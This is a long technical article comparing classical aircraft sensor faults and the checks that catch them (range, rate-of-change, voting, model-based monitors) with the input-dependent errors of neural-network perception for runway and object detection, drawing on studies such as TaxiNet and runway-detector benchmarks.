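# How the errors of learned perception differ from classical sensor faults

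## What faults were aircraft sensor checks built to catch?

A sensor fault occurs when a sensor departs from its specified behaviour, usually because something in it or on it has broken, frozen or come loose. Aircraft designers have guarded flight controls against these faults since at least the 1960s. A learned error is a wrong output from a neural network that is running exactly as its makers built it. Learned errors come from a newer kind of equipment, the learned perception component, which consists of a neural network and its input and output processing. It turns raw data from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a laser range-finder) into an estimate of the world, such as a runway position or a list of nearby aircraft. Because both sensor faults and learned errors give the flight computer wrong values, several groups of engineers have proposed treating the network like a sensor that may be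 wrong, and checking its output with methods first developed for vanes, probes and gyroscopes.

### Fault, error, failure

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal. In a thermocouple, a temperature difference between two metal junctions produces a small voltage. An angle-of-attack vane, a small blade on the side of the fuselage, turns to line up with the airflow, and its position gives the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls. Each sensor outputs a single number for a single quantity many times a second, and a one-line equation relates the two.

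Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a vane bent by a bird. An error is the wrong value that results, such as a reading of 12 degrees when the true angle is 3. A failure occurs when the system no longer does its job, for instance when the flight computer acts on the wrong reading and pushes the nose down. Some faults produce no error, at least for a while. A frozen vane, for example, reads correctly until the true angle changes. If an error does occur, it may still be caught before it causes a failure.

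Zolghadri (2013), in *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems*, uses a standard definition of a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its standard condition. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, a study by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the sensor's output when nothing is wrong with what is being measured. It also notes that the field has no consensus on terminology. Both definitions require a standard to deviate from, which for a vane or a thermometer is on the data sheet.

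### What a broken sensor looks like over time

Balaban and colleagues write most of their fault types as short equations. Below, X is what a healthy sensor would read and Y is what the faulty one outputs. The last two rows, the spike and the oscillation, come from work on flight controls.

| Fault | Equation | Appearance over time | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Y = X + δ + noise | constant offset | wrong calibration |
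| Drift | Y = X + δ(t) + noise | offset that changes slowly | long exposure to heat |
| Scaling | Y = α(t)·X + noise | right shape, wrong size | a crack in a piezoelectric crystal |
| Stuck | Y = C + noise | level line, whatever the aircraft does | ice or a jammed pivot |
| Lost signal | Y = 0 + noise | level line at zero | a broken lead |
| Spike | Y = X, apart from one brief jump | a needle in the trace | electrical interference |
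| Oscillation | Y = X + a·cos(ωt + φ) | steady wobble on top of the true signal | a fault in the electronics |

Any of these faults can also come and go at random, and such intermittent faults are the hardest to diagnose. Specialists call a fault "tame" if its signal stays close to the normal range and moves with the true value. Bias and drift can both be tame.

Balaban and colleagues review eight sensor types and list mundane problems such as corroded junctions, crystals that come unglued from the surface they measure, leads loosened by fatigue, and resistance thermometers that drift by several degrees a year in high heat. Few recordings of real faults exist, and it is difficult to provoke a particular fault on purpose, so the team simulated bias, drift, scaling and drop-out and injected them into data from an electromechanical actuator. The catalogue of fault types is based more on knowledge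 of how the hardware breaks than on counts of failures in service.

### The checks

A range check rejects any reading that the aircraft cannot physically produce, such as an angle of attack of 90 degrees in cruise. It catches a signal that runs off to the end of its scale, and it catches a lost signal if the designer chose a scale that puts zero volts outside the legal range. It does not catch a wrong but plausible reading. A rate-of-change check limits how much the reading may change from one sample to the next. An airliner has too much inertia for its angle of attack to go from 3 degrees to 12 in a hundredth of a second, so a jump of that size must come from the sensor. This check catches spikes and sudden steps but misses slow drift.

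A stuck sensor can also pass range and jump checks, since a constant never jumps and usually lies in range. Ossmann and Joos, in *Combining sensor monitoring and fault tolerant control*, therefore add a frozen-value check, which tests whether the output changes when the input does. They also use a recursive Fourier transform, which picks out regular frequencies, to find oscillations. Oscillations need a separate check because one from a single sensor can pass through the control laws and move several control surfaces, at an amplitude too small for an ordinary limit to catch. Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri (2013), in *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System*, simulated oscillations of half a degree and one degree, at frequencies from 0.2 to 10 hertz. With three healthy sensors at the start, detection took between 0.07 and 0.63 seconds.

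Each of these checks can work on one sensor alone, but the main check used on airliners needs several. Commercial aircraft generally carry three dedicated sensors for airspeed and three for angle of attack, according to Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues, in *AIRBUS efforts towards advanced real-time Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control*. A monitor compares the three readings and declares a unit faulty if it differs by more than a threshold for longer than a confirmation time. Zolghadri notes that a tight threshold causes false alarms from normal fluctuation, but loosening it lets bigger errors through. Similarly, a longer confirmation time keeps small timing differences between units from being treated as faults, but gives a real error more time to act on the controls. Instead of a plain clock, Berdjag and colleagues use a counter that goes up by two at every sample in which a unit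 completely disagrees with the others and down by one at every sample in which it fully agrees. The count therefore builds up if a disagreement lasts and falls back if it passes.

The control laws still need a value while the clock runs, and a voter supplies it. The simplest voter takes the middle of the three readings, so one wild reading cannot drag the output outside the range of the two good ones. Berdjag and colleagues describe an industrial variant that gives half the weight to the middle reading and a quarter to each of the others. Once only two units remain, the output is their mean. If they then differ by more than the threshold, the system drops both and holds the last correct value, because there is no way to tell from two conflicting readings which one is wrong. Such logic is small enough for mathematical proof. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*,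 AP, Babu and John (2025) design and verify a generic avionics voter with Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a flight-control function called MCAS pushes the nose down at high angles of attack. After two fatal accidents, Boeing made MCAS compare the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. According to Boeing's *737 MAX software updates*, MCAS now stays off if the vanes disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted.

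Another kind of check compares a measurement with a value computed from other measurements. Angle of attack is related to airspeed, attitude and acceleration, so a faulty vane's readings become inconsistent with the others. Ossmann and Joos monitor each of the six air-data sensors with a filter that uses inertial measurements and control commands but not the other five sensors. A fault in one sensor therefore cannot affect the diagnosis of another, and a single good vane is enough to keep the normal control law running. They report no false alarms in around 3,000 fault-free simulated flights and no missed detections in the same number of flights with faults. Detection took 0.87 seconds on average and 11.04 seconds at worst. The 737 MAX uses a simpler check of this kind. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes monitors that check whether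 the vanes move as the nose rises on take-off and flag any vane that does not.

Finally, units run built-in tests for faults such as a broken circuit, then set a status flag that marks their output as valid or invalid. Satcom Guru (2021), a specialist blog, explains that these tests can miss a vane that a bird strike has bent or somebody has calibrated wrongly. The electrical circuit is still sound, so the air data unit passes on the wrong angle as valid. Engineers call this "valid erroneous" data.

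### Three vanes

Suppose three vanes read 3.0, 3.1 and 12.0 degrees, and the monitor has a threshold of 2 degrees and a confirmation time of one second (round numbers, for illustration). The control laws immediately use the middle value, 3.1. The third vane differs from it by 8.9 degrees, so after one second the monitor excludes that vane and the output becomes the mean of the other two, 3.05. A range check would have missed the fault, because an aircraft can fly at 12 degrees.

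The blended voter does less well here. Its output is half of 3.1 plus a quarter each of 3.0 and 12.0, or 5.3 degrees. That is more than 2 degrees too high, and the error lasts until the fault is confirmed, when the output jumps down to 3.05. Berdjag and colleagues describe a threshold around the blended value. The two good vanes are 2.3 and 2.2 degrees away from 5.3, so a 2-degree threshold would put all three vanes out of bounds. A designer who uses blending has to allow for the bad reading's effect on the blend, either by widening the threshold or by comparing each vane with the middle value instead.

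If the third vane starts in agreement with the others and drifts by 0.1 degree a minute, it reaches the 2-degree threshold after 20 minutes. It would take 55 minutes to reach a threshold of 5.5 degrees. With three vanes and middle-value voting, the delay has almost no effect on the output, which stays with the two good vanes throughout. If there are only two vanes and the output is their mean, a drift in one moves the output by half as much, so it is 1 degree off by the time the monitor reacts at the 2-degree threshold.

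A vane stuck at 3.1 degrees is harder to find. In steady cruise the three vanes read 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, so comparing them reveals nothing. The frozen-value check doesn't flag the stuck vane either, because the healthy vanes are steady too. When the pilot pulls up, the two healthy vanes go to 7.0 and 7.1 while the third stays at 3.1. It is now 3.9 degrees from the middle value, and a second later the system rejects it. The fault may have been there for hours, but it was harmless and undetectable while the stuck reading matched the true angle.

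### What the checks take for granted

These checks assume that sensor faults are rare, have physical causes, affect units separately, and are unrelated to what is in front of the aircraft.

Sensor faults are rare enough that a confirmation time is tolerable and a three-unit system that can cope with one fault counts as safe. Goupil and colleagues call the loss of all airspeed and angle-of-attack measurements extremely improbable, but add that it cannot be ruled out theoretically. Their test scenarios for new detection methods include from zero to six simultaneous faults.

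Because classical sensor faults have physical causes, engineers can work through a finite list of them. Zolghadri writes that with current techniques "all expected failures are anticipated", which is true by definition but a little worrying, because it leaves out the failures nobody expected. The big test campaigns use faults from the list. Rosa, Fabrizi and Kerr (2017), in *FDI Design and Verification using a High-Fidelity Industrial Airbus Nonlinear Simulator*, tested faults including freezes, noise, oscillations, biases and runaways, and report 99.7 per cent true detections over 2,106 simulated runs with faults. The clean record of Ossmann and Joos comes from the same European project, RECONFIGURE. Both results are strong for the faults tested, but neither campaign could measure how the system would handle a fault that nobody had thought to inject.

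Voting depends most of all on sensors failing independently. If two of the three vanes freeze at 3.1 degrees before the pull-up, the middle value stays at 3.1 and the monitor rejects the only working vane. Rosa and colleagues turned to model-based methods partly because voting may miss a fault that affects more than one redundant sensor. Designers also use dissimilar equipment and mount it in different places so that a single bird or patch of ice does not affect every unit, but accidents have shown that this does not always work.

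A vane's faults do not depend on the scene around the aircraft. This is seldom mentioned, probably because it is so obvious. A bent vane stays bent whether the aircraft is over the sea or a city, at noon or at dusk. Weather matters, but it acts through the hardware, as when ice jams the pivot or heat ages the wire. It therefore makes sense to state a vane's failure rate per flight hour and to expect bench test results to hold in flight.

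### A network in the place of a sensor

A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers. A network for landing reduces them to a handful, such as the image coordinates of the runway's four corners, from which geometry gives the aircraft's position. Other networks detect objects and output a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the length of the list varies from image to image. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies a camera-based network that guides an uninhabited aircraft down the middle of a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses runway detection as its test case, describes such networks as interpreting complex sensor signals to provide the state estimates that decision and control rely on.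 These networks therefore occupy the position of a sensor in the block diagram.

No simple equation relates the pixels to the position, however, and a network cannot be approved in the usual way. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that under the aviation software standard, each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that verify them. A network has millions of learned parameters, and nobody can trace a requirement to any one of them. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a San Francisco company that develops autonomous flight. The paper proposes treating the network as a black box, measuring its performance over the conditions in which it will operate, much as engineers qualify hardware, and surrounding it with conventional systems that bound and monitor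 its output.

The term "untrusted sensor" describes this arrangement from the outside. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form, structures that combine untrusted elements with trusted ones so that the whole counts as safe. In one such pattern, runtime assurance, monitors check the network's inputs and outputs and switch to a simpler, more trusted function when they detect a condition that could violate safety.

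Pairing a complex function with a monitor and a backup is appealing partly because the function can then be developed less rigorously. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level E up to level A. If the monitor and the backup meet level A, current practice allows the complex function to meet only level C. An illustrative hazard table in Durand and colleagues gives an idea of how much looser the function's requirement can be. The aircraft may get its latitude wrong no more than once in ten million approaches, while the runway detector, one contributor to that position, may miss the runway once in ten thousand. The table lists a missed runway as the detector's only failure and omits the case where it reports a runway in the wrong place.

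*Certified Control*, a proposal from MIT, separates trusted from untrusted parts more precisely than the phrase "untrusted sensor" does. Its small trusted base consists of the monitor, the sensors and the actuators. The perception system is outside that base, so the design trusts the camera but not the network that interprets the image. It also relies on an old observation from computer science that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

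Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, but they are more guarded about using it with a network. Separating the network from the monitor can probably keep a network fault from making the monitor fail. The network still has to reach level C, and something has to correctly detect all of its failure conditions under all operating conditions. They say it is unclear whether either requirement is feasible.

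## Where does a perception network's error come from if nothing is broken?

An error in the estimated runway position can come from the camera, the computer that runs the network, or the network itself. Only errors from the network itself are learned errors.

Cameras break much as vanes and probes do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists defective pixels, shifted pixels and electronic noise among the hardware failures that can spoil a network's input. If a camera freezes, the network keeps receiving the same picture and returning the same position, which is an ordinary stuck fault. A knock that turns the camera by half a degree adds a half-degree bias to every bearing measured from its pictures. A stray particle can also flip a bit in the computer memory that holds the network's parameters, and the outputs may then be wrong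 until somebody reloads the parameters.

A constant fault in the picture can produce a varying error in the output, which the equation for a constant bias, Y = X + δ, does not describe. Mud on the lens has little effect while it covers only sky, but the network may lose the runway when the aircraft banks and the runway moves behind the mud.

The stored description of the runway can also be wrong. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing simulator that separates such faults from ordinary changes of scene. If the user changes the drawn runway and its stored dimensions together, the result is another airport. Changing only the stored dimensions creates a map fault, and changing the camera's calibration creates a camera fault. Dusk, fog or a flock of birds in front of the runway makes it harder to find, but all the equipment works and neither fault is present.

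### An error that depends on the input

The error of an intact network is

e(x) = f(x) − y(x)

where x is the input, f is the trained network and y is the truth. If an aircraft is 0.5 metres left of the centreline and the network outputs 2 metres left, the error is 1.5 metres. For runway corners, Zhu and colleagues obtain y by geometry: they project the known corners onto the image from the aircraft's true position, then compare the result with the corners that the network found. Subtraction makes no sense for a list of objects, so there e(x) stands for any mismatch between the list and the scene.

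The error e(x) depends on the picture and not on time, unlike a drift δ(t), which depends on one piece of hardware and its history. Durand and colleagues consider only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and these always give the same output for the same input. Restarting such a network therefore does not remove the error, and an identical spare given the same picture makes the same one. Engineers often round a network's parameters to fit it onto an aircraft computer, and this can alter the result slightly, as can the timing of parallel calculations. There is no reason to expect such differences to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

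Strictly, y is a property of the scene, and the picture may not contain enough information to recover it. In thick fog the picture is the same grey whether or not there is a runway ahead, so no network can be right in both cases. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) describes a milder case from work at Airbus. Late in the approach the two near corners of the runway leave the picture, and a method that calculates position from the corners can fail. An average of 3.4 of the four corners were visible in the training photographs, which came from 230 real approaches. The runway's edges often stay in view for longer, so the researchers train the network to find those as well.

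The error can also change abruptly when the picture changes only a little. Durand and colleagues call this local instability a major failure mode of learned models. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) looked for it in a network that finds runway corners. They rotated the picture, as a banking aircraft would, and changed its contrast. In some cases, the calculated position was more than a kilometre out. A standard search method, which follows the slope of the error uphill, did worse than trying changes at random, which they attribute to the error's irregular shape. Even if the network works well in two neighbouring conditions, an engineer therefore can't assume that it works well between them.

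### How training leaves errors behind

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the average mismatch between its outputs and the labels on a set of example pictures. If training succeeds, the average error on those examples is small, but the error on some of them may still be large, and there is no guarantee about the error on other pictures.

The formula for the mismatch can make the worst errors hard to remove. Fritsch and colleagues explain that detectors of the popular YOLO family typically score a corner by exp(−d²/2s²κ²), where d is its distance from the true corner, s² is the area of the object in the picture and κ is a tolerance. Training adjusts the network to bring this score close to 1. Suppose the runway covers 10,000 pixels and κ is 0.035, the value they use for evaluation. A corner 3.5 pixels out scores 0.61, one 10 pixels out scores 0.02, and beyond 20 pixels the score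 is practically zero. Moving a corner from 30 pixels out to 20 therefore changes the score by almost nothing, so training corrects a gross error less than a modest one. People use this formula because it makes training more stable and improves the average result.

Gaps in the training data are the most obvious cause of error. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained eleven runway detectors that differed only in the source of their training pictures: two flight simulators, three virtual globes, or some combination. A detector trained only on pictures from the X-Plane simulator did well on new X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from every other source. They suspect it had overfitted to the way X-Plane draws runways and their textures. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average.

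Such a detector has come to depend on something that merely accompanies the object. The same problem can arise with real photographs. Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Runway vs. Taxiway*, trained a network to tell runways from taxiways, starting with 500 pictures. The network kept confusing the two, although the team had assumed that 500 pictures would be enough because runway lines are white and taxiway lines are yellow. They traced the confusion to similar textures in the surrounding surface and to too little variety in the pictures. More pictures helped but did not fully solve the problem. They then cropped out the horizon and the land beside the runway, leaving the network little to go on except the lines.

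Labelling mistakes work differently, because the network may learn to reproduce them. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners and found that the coordinates were usually off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where the markings had been repainted. They had to correct the coordinates separately for each image source. Otherwise, a shift shared by many labels could have become a bias in the network. A test set with the same shift would have hidden that bias, because the network's wrong answers would have matched the wrong labels.

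Finally, conditions in service may differ from those in training. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog on the road that a network cannot classify correctly because it has no class for dogs. Objects from a familiar class may also look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer. But Ferreira and colleagues warn against blaming every error on unfamiliar input, since networks misclassify some ordinary pictures and correctly classify some strange ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the best classifier at the time of their survey was right only about 91 per cent of the time, even though the test pictures were assumed to be of the same kind as its training pictures.

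### TaxiNet

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) traced a network's failures to particular features of the scene. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steered an aircraft along a runway centreline. Its network used pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset and its angle to the centreline, and a conventional, hand-written controller then steered. The university researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes, runs them in a simulator and records which ones lead to failures. Boeing did not tell them in advance which pictures it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

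The test runs varied in six ways: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its offset, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It passed only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway.

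Early morning runs failed consistently, which the team attributed to dim light. Failures also clustered about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and the markings disappear. At two o'clock the system did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, the fluctuations in performance disappeared.

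To find the source of the failures, researchers reran the failed cases with the true offset and angle in place of the network's estimates. The controller passed every case. All the failures therefore came from the network's estimates, even though no part of the network was broken.

The team next trained new versions on new pictures, keeping the number of pictures and the training settings the same.

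| Training pictures | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of all six factors | 82% | 3.9% |
| Even spread over all six factors | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new mixes of pictures removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Since the number of pictures had not changed, their content must have been the problem. The errors at the crossing were harder to remove. Even the last version usually strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team trained the random-mix network further with added pictures of the crossing, and its pass rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Retraining a network can move its errors around in this way, whereas repairing a vane does not make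 it misread at some other angle.

TaxiNet was a simple prototype, and Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system. The percentages have little bearing on what a current network could do. They also come entirely from X-Plane, the simulator whose pictures transferred worst in the later runway study. The method remains more useful than the percentages. Fremont and colleagues varied the scene, found the clusters of failures, then removed the suspected cause to see whether the failures went away.

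### Error rates by light and weather

Bougacha and colleagues kept to good weather, partly because some of their picture sources cannot produce night or bad weather, so their runway results give no error rates for fog or darkness. Drone research provides error rates for such conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different design that look for lost people in aerial pictures. They added nine simulated effects, such as smoke, rain and low light, each at three strengths. They set each detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a person, on clear pictures and kept it there for the altered ones, as an operator in the field would have to.

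In one of the study's two sets of pictures, rain reduced the detectors' recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds, by at most 11 per cent. At the strongest low-light setting, which corresponds to a dim dusk with about a twentieth of the original light, none of the three detectors found anyone in either set. Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures almost equally, yet one detector had a recall of 0.39 in one and 0.06 in the other, so contrast alone does not predict the error. The study is a preprint by two high-school students, and most of its effects are synthetic, but it also included 300 real night photographs, in which 2 of 759 people were detected. Training on milder darkness recovered some recall in the simulated dusk but did not help with the real night photographs.

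Light fog can cause most of the performance loss seen in dense fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that a detector's score for finding drones fell from 0.492 in clear air to 0.114 in the densest fog, with the steepest losses at the lighter fog levels. A test with only clear air and dense fog would not have shown this pattern.

An object's size and background affect detection even in good light. In *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a camera system for avoiding other aircraft can track an intruder with 95 per cent probability only if the intruder spans at least 14 pixels. The reliable range is therefore about 163 times the intruder's frontal size, or 525 metres for one test aircraft and 287 metres for a smaller drone. For thermal cameras, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found the worst performance against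 urban scenes and buildings. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detection on the road was least stable at night, with pedestrians and buses missed in its example pictures. But real test pictures of bad weather are scarce. One well-known set of foggy road scenes has only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

A network's failure rate therefore means little without the mix of conditions under which it was measured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network misses the runway once in 10,000 clear approaches and once in 10 hazy ones. An airline that meets haze on 1 per cent of approaches will see about 1.1 misses per thousand, while one that meets it on 10 per cent will see about 10, even though the network is the same and nothing in it has broken. For this reason, Durand and colleagues ask applicants for certification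 to list the operating conditions and their expected proportions.

### What the wrong output looks like

Many of the errors above are missed objects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that these errors are silent, since an empty result looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has failed to find them. The detector mostly located people well when it did find them. In the fog study, the boxes around the drones that were still detected also fitted about as well in dense fog as in clear air.

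The opposite error, a phantom object, can occur even in clear weather. *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026) tested several ways of searching a simulated city for a landing marker. Two produced more false detections in poor visibility, but a spiral search pattern produced more in clear conditions, possibly because it passed over more sunlit surfaces that resembled the marker. A network can also detect a real object but give it the wrong class. In the thermal study, some of the objects falsely detected as drones were aircraft.

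When the runway is small in the picture, an error of a few pixels can become a large error in the aircraft's estimated position. Theau and Ducoffe fed runway corners from 1,000 pictures into a standard geometric solver, which calculates the aircraft's position from where the corners appear in the picture. The median position error was about 70 metres with the true corners and about 201 metres with the network's corners.

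The network can also measure the wrong object accurately. Theau and Ducoffe's system takes the runway with the highest confidence score and matches its corners to the stored coordinates of the runway it expects. Suppose an aircraft is lined up with the right-hand of two identical parallel runways, 400 metres apart, and the network picks the left-hand one. Even if it places all four corners perfectly, the solver will put the aircraft 400 metres too far to the right. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, so the choice of runway comes up often.

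### What counts as correct?

Pressure is defined as force per unit area. A laboratory can compare a pressure sensor with a reference instrument at any point in its range, and the data sheet states how far apart the two may be. "Pedestrian" has no such definition. The people who label the training pictures decide whether the word covers a person pushing a bicycle, a child on somebody's shoulders or a pair of legs showing below a van, and they may not all decide the same way. Convention also determines how much error is acceptable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani count a person as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

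"Runway edge" could mean the painted line or the end of the pavement, and even "runway" needs a rule about which ones count. Bougacha and colleagues count a runway if the aircraft is inside its approach cone, a region with set limits on distance and angle. They trained one detector to report only these runways and another to also report runways in a border zone just outside the limits. Of the 8,178 runways in the border zone, the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808. The second still scored lower on the strict test, because that test counted every real runway it found in the border zone as a false detection. The team added a more lenient score, with the border runways to count chosen afterwards.

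Some quantities that a network measures are well defined. TaxiNet's offset from the centreline, for example, is a distance in metres, as well defined as any pressure. But even for such quantities, nobody can state exactly which pictures the accuracy holds for. A pressure sensor's data sheet gives a temperature range, while the runway case study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives a list of conditions, including distinctive markings, a fully visible runway and clear daylight. These conditions are sensible, but TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow occurred in clear daylight.

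Safety requirements are hard to write for the same reason. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its designers can require that the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle exceed the braking distance. But a car that should stop for a pedestrian and only slow down for a moving vehicle must distinguish the two, and nobody can write that condition directly in terms of pixel values.

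### Faults and functional insufficiencies

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 calls the cause of these hazards a functional insufficiency, which can be an incomplete specification or a function that doesn't perform well enough in some conditions. A circumstance that exposes the insufficiency is called a triggering condition. In these terms, TaxiNet's poor estimates were a performance insufficiency and the aircraft's shadow was a triggering condition.

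The distinction matters in practice because replacing a broken part fixes the problem, whereas a replacement network has the same insufficiency as the old one. Developers instead have to look for triggering conditions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. The boundary between the two standards is not always clear. Mislabelled training pictures are somebody's mistake, much like a software bug, and one could argue that they belong with the faults. A shortage of pictures taken at dusk fits more naturally under insufficiency, yet both problems leave an intact network that gives wrong answers.

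Attackers can also cause errors by altering a scene or a picture so that the network gives a confident wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues mention a car's network that mistakes lines painted on a road for lane markings. The nearest equivalent in conventional navigation is a false satellite signal, which makes a healthy receiver calculate a wrong position. In both cases the equipment works as built and can mark its output as valid. However, the false signal has to imitate a published format, and engineers can add a digital signature to the genuine signal, but they cannot do the same for the appearance of a runway. A crafted picture also exploits the particular function that a network has learned, so the change may look harmless to a person. Durand and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely to affect the view of a whole airport, but they still want networks to withstand small changes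 in the input, because these also happen in normal operation.

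## Which standard sensor checks notice a learned error?

The standard checks on vanes and probes need only a stream of outputs, so engineers can apply them to a neural network without knowing how it works inside. Whether a check catches a learned error depends on what the wrong output looks like. A fair test of the checks includes four errors: a missed object, a phantom object, a runway corner placed on the wrong marking, and a class label that keeps changing.

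### Four errors against the checks

Suppose a camera-based detector misses a drone ahead and outputs an empty list of objects. A range check accepts this because the sky is usually empty. A frozen-value check has to accept a list that stays empty, or it would sound an alarm on every clear flight. A rate-of-change check finds no change if the drone was never on the list. But if the detector finds the drone and then loses it, the list becomes one entry shorter, and a check for vanishing objects can flag the loss. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* mentions a monitor that looks for disappearing objects, flipping labels and boxes of abnormal size or position. Such a monitor needs a rule about where objects may disappear, since real ones leave the picture or pass behind buildings.

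A phantom aircraft fails a range check only if its size, speed or position is impossible, for instance if it has a wingspan of 300 metres. Its sudden appearance is weak evidence of an error, because real aircraft also appear suddenly when they come out from behind clouds. Designers can require a detection to persist for several images before the system acts on it, much as a vane monitor waits for its confirmation time. This requirement removes phantoms that flicker, but not those caused by something real in the scene, such as a sunlit patch of roof, because they last as long as the view does. It also delays the response to every real aircraft.

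The wrong marking is harder to catch. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) includes a test case in which predicted runway points lie 184 metres in front of their true locations. If a network moved all four corners that far towards the aircraft, the calculated distance to the runway would be 184 metres too short, and an aircraft on a three-degree descent would fly about 10 metres too low. Every value would be in range, and the corners would spread apart smoothly in the picture as the aircraft came closer, so the range, frozen-value and rate-of-change checks would all miss the error. The calculated height would be correct and would match a radio altimeter's reading, but the calculated position would differ from a satellite receiver's. A rate-of-change check would help only if the network switched markings during the approach.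 The calculated position would then jump by 184 metres between two pictures, while an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers 2.3 metres in a thirtieth of a second. The paper compares the runway points with one another, using a test adapted from satellite navigation.

A changing label has no rate of change in the usual sense, because there is no distance between "vehicle" and "bicycle" on which to set a limit. A range check accepts any label on the list. A designer can count the changes instead, but must decide how many are too many, since a label may reasonably change as an object comes closer. A plain confirmation clock also handles intermittent disagreement badly. If the camera and the radar switch between disagreeing and agreeing about a label every half second, a one-second clock restarts each time and never runs out. Berdjag and colleagues' counter would keep rising, because it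 goes up faster than it comes down.

Built-in tests check only the hardware, which is sound in all four cases, so the status flag stays valid. Comparing three units does not help if all three run the same network on the same picture. The remaining option is to compare the output with a different kind of sensor, or with a value computed from other measurements. Radar can detect the drone that the camera missed, provided that it covers the same patch of sky. The second sensor must also measure the quantity being checked, so a radar that gives only distance and speed cannot check a label.

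The table shows whether each check catches each error. The entries for sensor faults assume that one of three vanes is bad, and the entries for learned errors assume that three copies of one network receive the same picture.

| Error | Range | Rate of change | Frozen value | Three identical units | Different sensor or computed value | Status flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Only if out of range | No | Yes, once the input changes | Yes, at the next manoeuvre | Yes, at the next manoeuvre | Only if the circuit fails |
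| Drift | Only at the end of the range | No | No | Yes, past the threshold | Yes, past the threshold | No |
| Spike | Only if very large | Yes | No | Middle value removes it | Only if it lasts long enough | No |
| Missed object | No | Only if the object was on the list before | No | No | Only if the other sensor detects it | No |
| Phantom object | Only if physically impossible | Only if it moves impossibly | No | No | Only if the other sensor covers that place | No |
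| Wrong marking | No | Only if the network switches markings | No | No | Only if the other sensor measures distance | No |
| Changing label | No | Only with an added count of changes | No | No | Only if the other sensor also gives labels | No |

### What makes an output plausible?

People often describe learned errors as plausible-looking. For a single number, the checks give this a definite meaning. An output z at step t is plausible if it satisfies

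- z_min ≤ z(t) ≤ z_max,
- |z(t) − z(t−1)| ≤ r,
- |z(t) − ẑ(t)| ≤ c,

where r is the largest permitted step, ẑ is a value from another source and c is the permitted disagreement. An output can meet all three conditions and be wrong. Whether it counts as plausible also depends on which checks the designer has fitted.

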